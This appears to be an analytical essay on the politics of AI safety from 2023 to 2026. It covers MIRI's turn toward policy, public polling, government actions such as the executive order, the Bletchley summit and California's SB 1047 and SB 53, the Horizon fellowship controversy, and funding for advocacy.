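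The 2026 signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). In 2023, only three DeepMind researchers had signed the pause letter. That letter's signatories wanted training to stop immediately, while those who signed in 2026 wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), blurred that difference. CNN also linked the 2026 letter to a serious security incident at OpenAI that month, so events may have persuaded these employees as much as any campaign did.

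None of this had much effect on what Americans called their country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has a category for the advancement of computers and technology, which would include most answers about AI. In every month from March to September 2026, including the two surveys after the employees' letter, 1% of respondents or fewer gave an answer in that category. In September, 30% named the government and 13% named inflation.

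Politicians can pay attention to a subject even if it scores low in this table. The environment, including climate change, and national security also got 1% each in September, and both have had ministries, laws and large budgets for decades. Even so, AI safety was not among the issues that voters mentioned unprompted, though it had gained the attention of many of the people who build AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 forecasters expect about 12% of Americans to name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028, roughly the same share as named inflation in September 2026.

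## What policy decisions and attacks on the field's credibility show about legitimacy

In every 2023 poll, more Americans wanted AI development to slow down than to speed up, but only companies and governments could slow it. Some people in AI safety concluded that the field's main problem was political. They thought more grants and researchers would achieve little while officials were unwilling to restrict AI companies or distrusted the people asking for restrictions.

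Few people in 2023 compared political will directly with money and talent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, came closest. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, and said the institute had changed course during 2023. Most other comparisons came later, after several attempts at regulation had failed.

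### Why MIRI put politics before research

MIRI had been losing confidence in research for years. In December 2020 it judged that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and Bourgon thought the rest of the field had made little progress on the central difficulties either. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task. MIRI did not expect anyone to learn how to control such systems in time.

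Political efforts had begun to look slightly less hopeless. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and many readers without technical training reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still called political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

MIRI wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood it far better. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said this halt should last "a very long time". If governments would not agree to that yet, they could build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought public opinion would have to shift further before governments did enough, but that early groundwork could help if a serious accident alarmed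 them.

This argument depends on pessimism about research as much as on hope about politics. One reader objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them had started from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists in the late 19th century had similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. The reader wanted more researchers with different ideas. If the reader was right, the field lacked original thinkers more than political support.

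Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also disagreed with the new priorities, in a note attached to the announcement. She thought that regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She expected little regulation in the next one to three years and placed more hope in a consensus among scientists. She saw good research as one way to earn political credibility.

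Another reader worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and companies then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings. Others replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

Money did not slow MIRI's political work. At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough in reserve for about two years (MIRI 2024). A member of its communications team said the institute had seemed quiet that year in large part because it was busy changing direction. One reader of MIRI's announcement had wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach. MIRI's tax status was another obstacle, because American law limits how much lobbying 501(c)(3) charities can do.

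### Access to governments in 2023

Officials were more willing to listen in 2023 than many people in the field had expected. In May a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman about regulating AI, and in July it heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In the autumn the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held private meetings called AI Insight Forums. Schumer opened the one Bourgon attended by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, while senators and their staff took notes.

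President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. People close to the field seem to have influenced it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week. Matheny had some reason to present RAND's work as influential, but he was not speaking to the public.

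At the Bletchley summit two days after the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

New lobbying and research groups also found officials willing to meet them. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was advertising for staff and aimed to become a major influence on AI policy.

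Officials were evidently paying attention to the field by then, but they had not agreed to anything that required a major sacrifice. The executive order required companies to report on their models but did not limit what they could build, and the Bletchley declaration was not binding. No government was close to considering the halt that MIRI wanted.

### Scientists who rejected the warnings

Many academics thought the warnings about extinction were a distraction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's statements in May by cautioning against "sci-fi" that was "dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had for years been pointing out the harm AI was already doing, and that this harm should get the attention.

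*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published a day after the extinction statement, questioned whether the signatories meant what they said. It argues that if they thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination. This is a fair challenge to an executive who expects catastrophe within a year or two. But someone who expects the danger to come from systems ten years away could consistently sign the statement and carry on with safety research.

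*Nature*'s June editorial against doomsday talk was potentially more damaging because scientists respect the journal. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about extinction sounded more like religion than research.

In July, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They argued that people can worry about present and future harms at the same time, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

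Price and Connelly's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its booster rockets could fail in freezing weather, and managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggested commercial flying, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude guide to the highest acceptable risk for AI that might threaten the whole species.

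Their rule is a good reason not to dismiss a warning from well-qualified people, but it gives a government little idea of what to do next. Suppose the acceptable number of expected deaths were the same for AI as for one shuttle launch:

Shuttle: 7 people × 1/100,000 = 0.00007 expected deaths

AI: 0.00007 ÷ 8 billion people ≈ 1 chance in 114 trillion

Nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend on the risk, and they would need some evidence of how likely it was.

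Price and Connelly also had an interest in the dispute, since Connelly ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. But no established institution yet existed to judge warnings about AI, and they reasonably doubted that *Nature*'s editors could have assessed the danger well enough to dismiss it. In August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) likewise argued that people could discuss present harms without ignoring the risk of extinction.

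More than 100 AI professors had signed the extinction statement, so scientific opinion was divided. The academic criticism did not stop governments from acting. The executive order and the Bletchley summit both came four months after *Nature*'s editorial.

### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading Schumer's work on AI each had one of these fellows, as did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system for AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

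A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts. Politico's sources objected to the possible conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic and a strong view about which risks mattered. Critics feared that its fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Politico's Brendan Bordelon wrote several articles on this network in late 2023. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes them as a series.

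The Horizon Institute for Public Service gave the fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, then paid for them to work in government or a think tank for one or two years. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He added that some people who had worked at AI companies were very critical of those companies.

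That answers the charge that Open Philanthropy told the fellows what to do. It is less convincing as an answer to concerns about how the fellows were selected, because people who already worry about catastrophic risk would raise it without being told to. Zwetsloot said he looked for a variety of perspectives, but outsiders could not easily check this.

His account also suggests that government lacked expertise it could use. At a Washington think tank in 2019, Zwetsloot had met technical experts who wanted to work on policy but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Most of Horizon's fellows received $105,000 a year, well below what a technology company would have paid them. Offices that could not have found or paid for such people readily accepted the fellows, so those offices had been shorter of money and trained people than of willingness to listen.

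But the way the field paid for this help damaged its reputation. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for the 2022 group of fellows. Another $3 million from the same source would have placed more experts but also given critics more to object to. Money from a wider range of donors might have avoided that, and Horizon was already trying to raise it.

There is little sign that the articles drove the fellows out. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. But the attacks continued, and the Washington Examiner later quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

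### FTX and OpenAI's board

FTX's collapse gave people in AI policy a reason to hide or drop their connection with effective altruism. Daniel Colson, who founded AIPI, tried to distance himself from the movement, though he had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college. Matsakis reported both facts and placed his group in the same ideological tradition as the others. Most of the experts the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed that autumn wanted AI safety organisations to drop the brand, but Colson's experience suggests that reporters would still mention the connection.

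In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators assumed the board had acted out of fear of the technology, though it never gave that as its reason. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

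People blamed the safety movement for the chaos after OpenAI's board removed Altman, whether or not the board had acted to protect safety. If it had, the attempt failed. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed Zwetsloot two weeks later, it described Open Philanthropy as an early backer of OpenAI that had committed $30 million to the company in 2017. Horizon had no part in the dispute but had to answer questions about Open Philanthropy, its funder. No one has measured how much the crisis changed officials' opinions, and the crisis came after the executive order and the summit.

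### The field's distance from universities

The most detailed academic study of the field from this period is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It examined how people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk formed a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It drew on the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Unlike *Nature*'s editorial, it did not set out to judge whether AI might kill everyone.

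These activities reinforce each other. A student joins a university group, reads the same books and forums as its other members, takes their career advice and goes to work for an AI company. The student continues to read and discuss research on those forums. Someone who agrees with the community at every step may rarely meet a well-informed critic. Ahmed and colleagues thought outsiders could not evaluate the field's claims without understanding this culture.

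Because the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and personal reputation, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check the work without knowing the people who did it.

This research supports the claim that a lack of standing held the field back less strongly. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community's influence had grown among companies, universities and governments, and that it persisted despite public criticism and the loss of FTX's money. They worried that the community had too much influence for the amount of outside scrutiny it received.

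Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside universities and peer review, the field moved faster but gave up the trust that people place in established science. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". In 2023 he had collected reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write the papers, or they were too busy.

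Some of these reasons are better than they sound. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Other machine learning researchers also post papers online before peer review. A reader of Transformer's article replied that most MATS scholars publish at major conferences, and that the criticism applied much less to research on AI governance. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from criticising people its funder supports.

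The criticism is probably most relevant to Thiergart's plan. A senator can invite anyone to a meeting, but a government's scientific advisers look for published evidence and colleagues they respect. If few advisers had read the field's work, its researchers could have met politicians and still failed to persuade the experts those politicians consulted.

### What happened after 2023

Alexander Berger judged in March 2025 that governments had been less interested in AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. The table shows what happened to some of the opportunities of 2023.

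| 2023 | Later |
|---|---|
| Senate's AI Insight Forums | No significant legislation in 2024 |
| Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit | France renamed the 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave safety a minor place |
| Britain's taskforce | Still testing models, now as the AI Security Institute |

California came closest to a strong law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks before release and protected employees who reported dangers. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

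Berger had not expected so much organised opposition. He thought some of it was natural, because AI had become more valuable to companies and governments while causing few large public harms. He also wondered whether safety advocates had gone too far. The original version of SB 1047 had turned some thoughtful and influential people against regulation, and he believed opposition from supporters of open-source AI had been damaging. A campaigner could reply that a weaker first draft would have left less room for compromise.

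A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same state senator. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic had endorsed it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

The main result at the national level so far is a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The signing came about two months after the employees' letter and the security incident at OpenAI, which fits Bourgon's expectation that officials would do more once something had alarmed them. But because the companies can break the accord, they have given up less than they would under even a modest law.

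### Weak credibility, strong opponents or too few advocates

Industry opposition and the details of the two bills do more than the field's poor reputation to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047, which a well-known AI safety group had sponsored. It would probably have rejected the bill if the field's reputation had been the main obstacle. That reputation had not obviously improved by the time Newsom signed SB 53, but SB 53 asked less of companies and met less resistance from them. Credibility may still have affected the veto, since a governor can override experts more easily when other experts disagree with them.

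The opponents had more money. According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about 4% of that. The figures are not directly comparable, because the companies also lobbied on taxes, competition law and much else, and Horizon does not lobby. Spending can't explain everything, because the same companies were just as rich in 2023, when officials were much more interested in safety.

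It is harder to tell whether the field had too few advocates. Someone who had built up an advocacy group in Washington later estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. In this person's view, researchers had already produced a dozen good policy ideas, but almost nobody was turning them into bills or persuading legislators to vote for them. The same critic counted four people with a research background for every former advocate on the teams that award AI safety grants, and thought these teams preferred research because they understood it better.

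The critic had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where judges scored applications against written criteria and the results were public. None of the main AI safety funders worked that way. Even the Long-Term Future Fund, which used numerical scores, did not tell applicants what earned a point. The critic had never learned what funders expected from the group's work in Congress, such as how many bills it should have helped to amend for $2 million. The critic would have turned the job down if they had expected too much for the budget.

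That complaint is reasonable, but the critic's group depended on such grants, and the complaint doesn't show that more advocates would have changed any votes. The critic admitted that it is nearly impossible to measure whether a governance paper makes catastrophe less likely, and the same is true of a meeting with a senator's staff. California provides some support for the argument, because advocates there got a bill through the legislature, although the governor could still stop it.

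A comment on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public appeals for a pause because doing so could reduce their influence. If she was right, some advocates lacked money because funders were protecting their own credibility. Grants would have solved the advocates' financial problem but might have made private persuasion harder.

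The law was another obstacle. The field's largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, gave through a private foundation, which cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. The field could therefore have plenty of money for research and still be short of money for politics. An adviser to AI safety donors argued in 2026 that this was still the case, and urged individuals, who face fewer restrictions, to give to lobbying groups instead of research charities. Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2023, told Matsakis that he was paying for the whole organisation himself.
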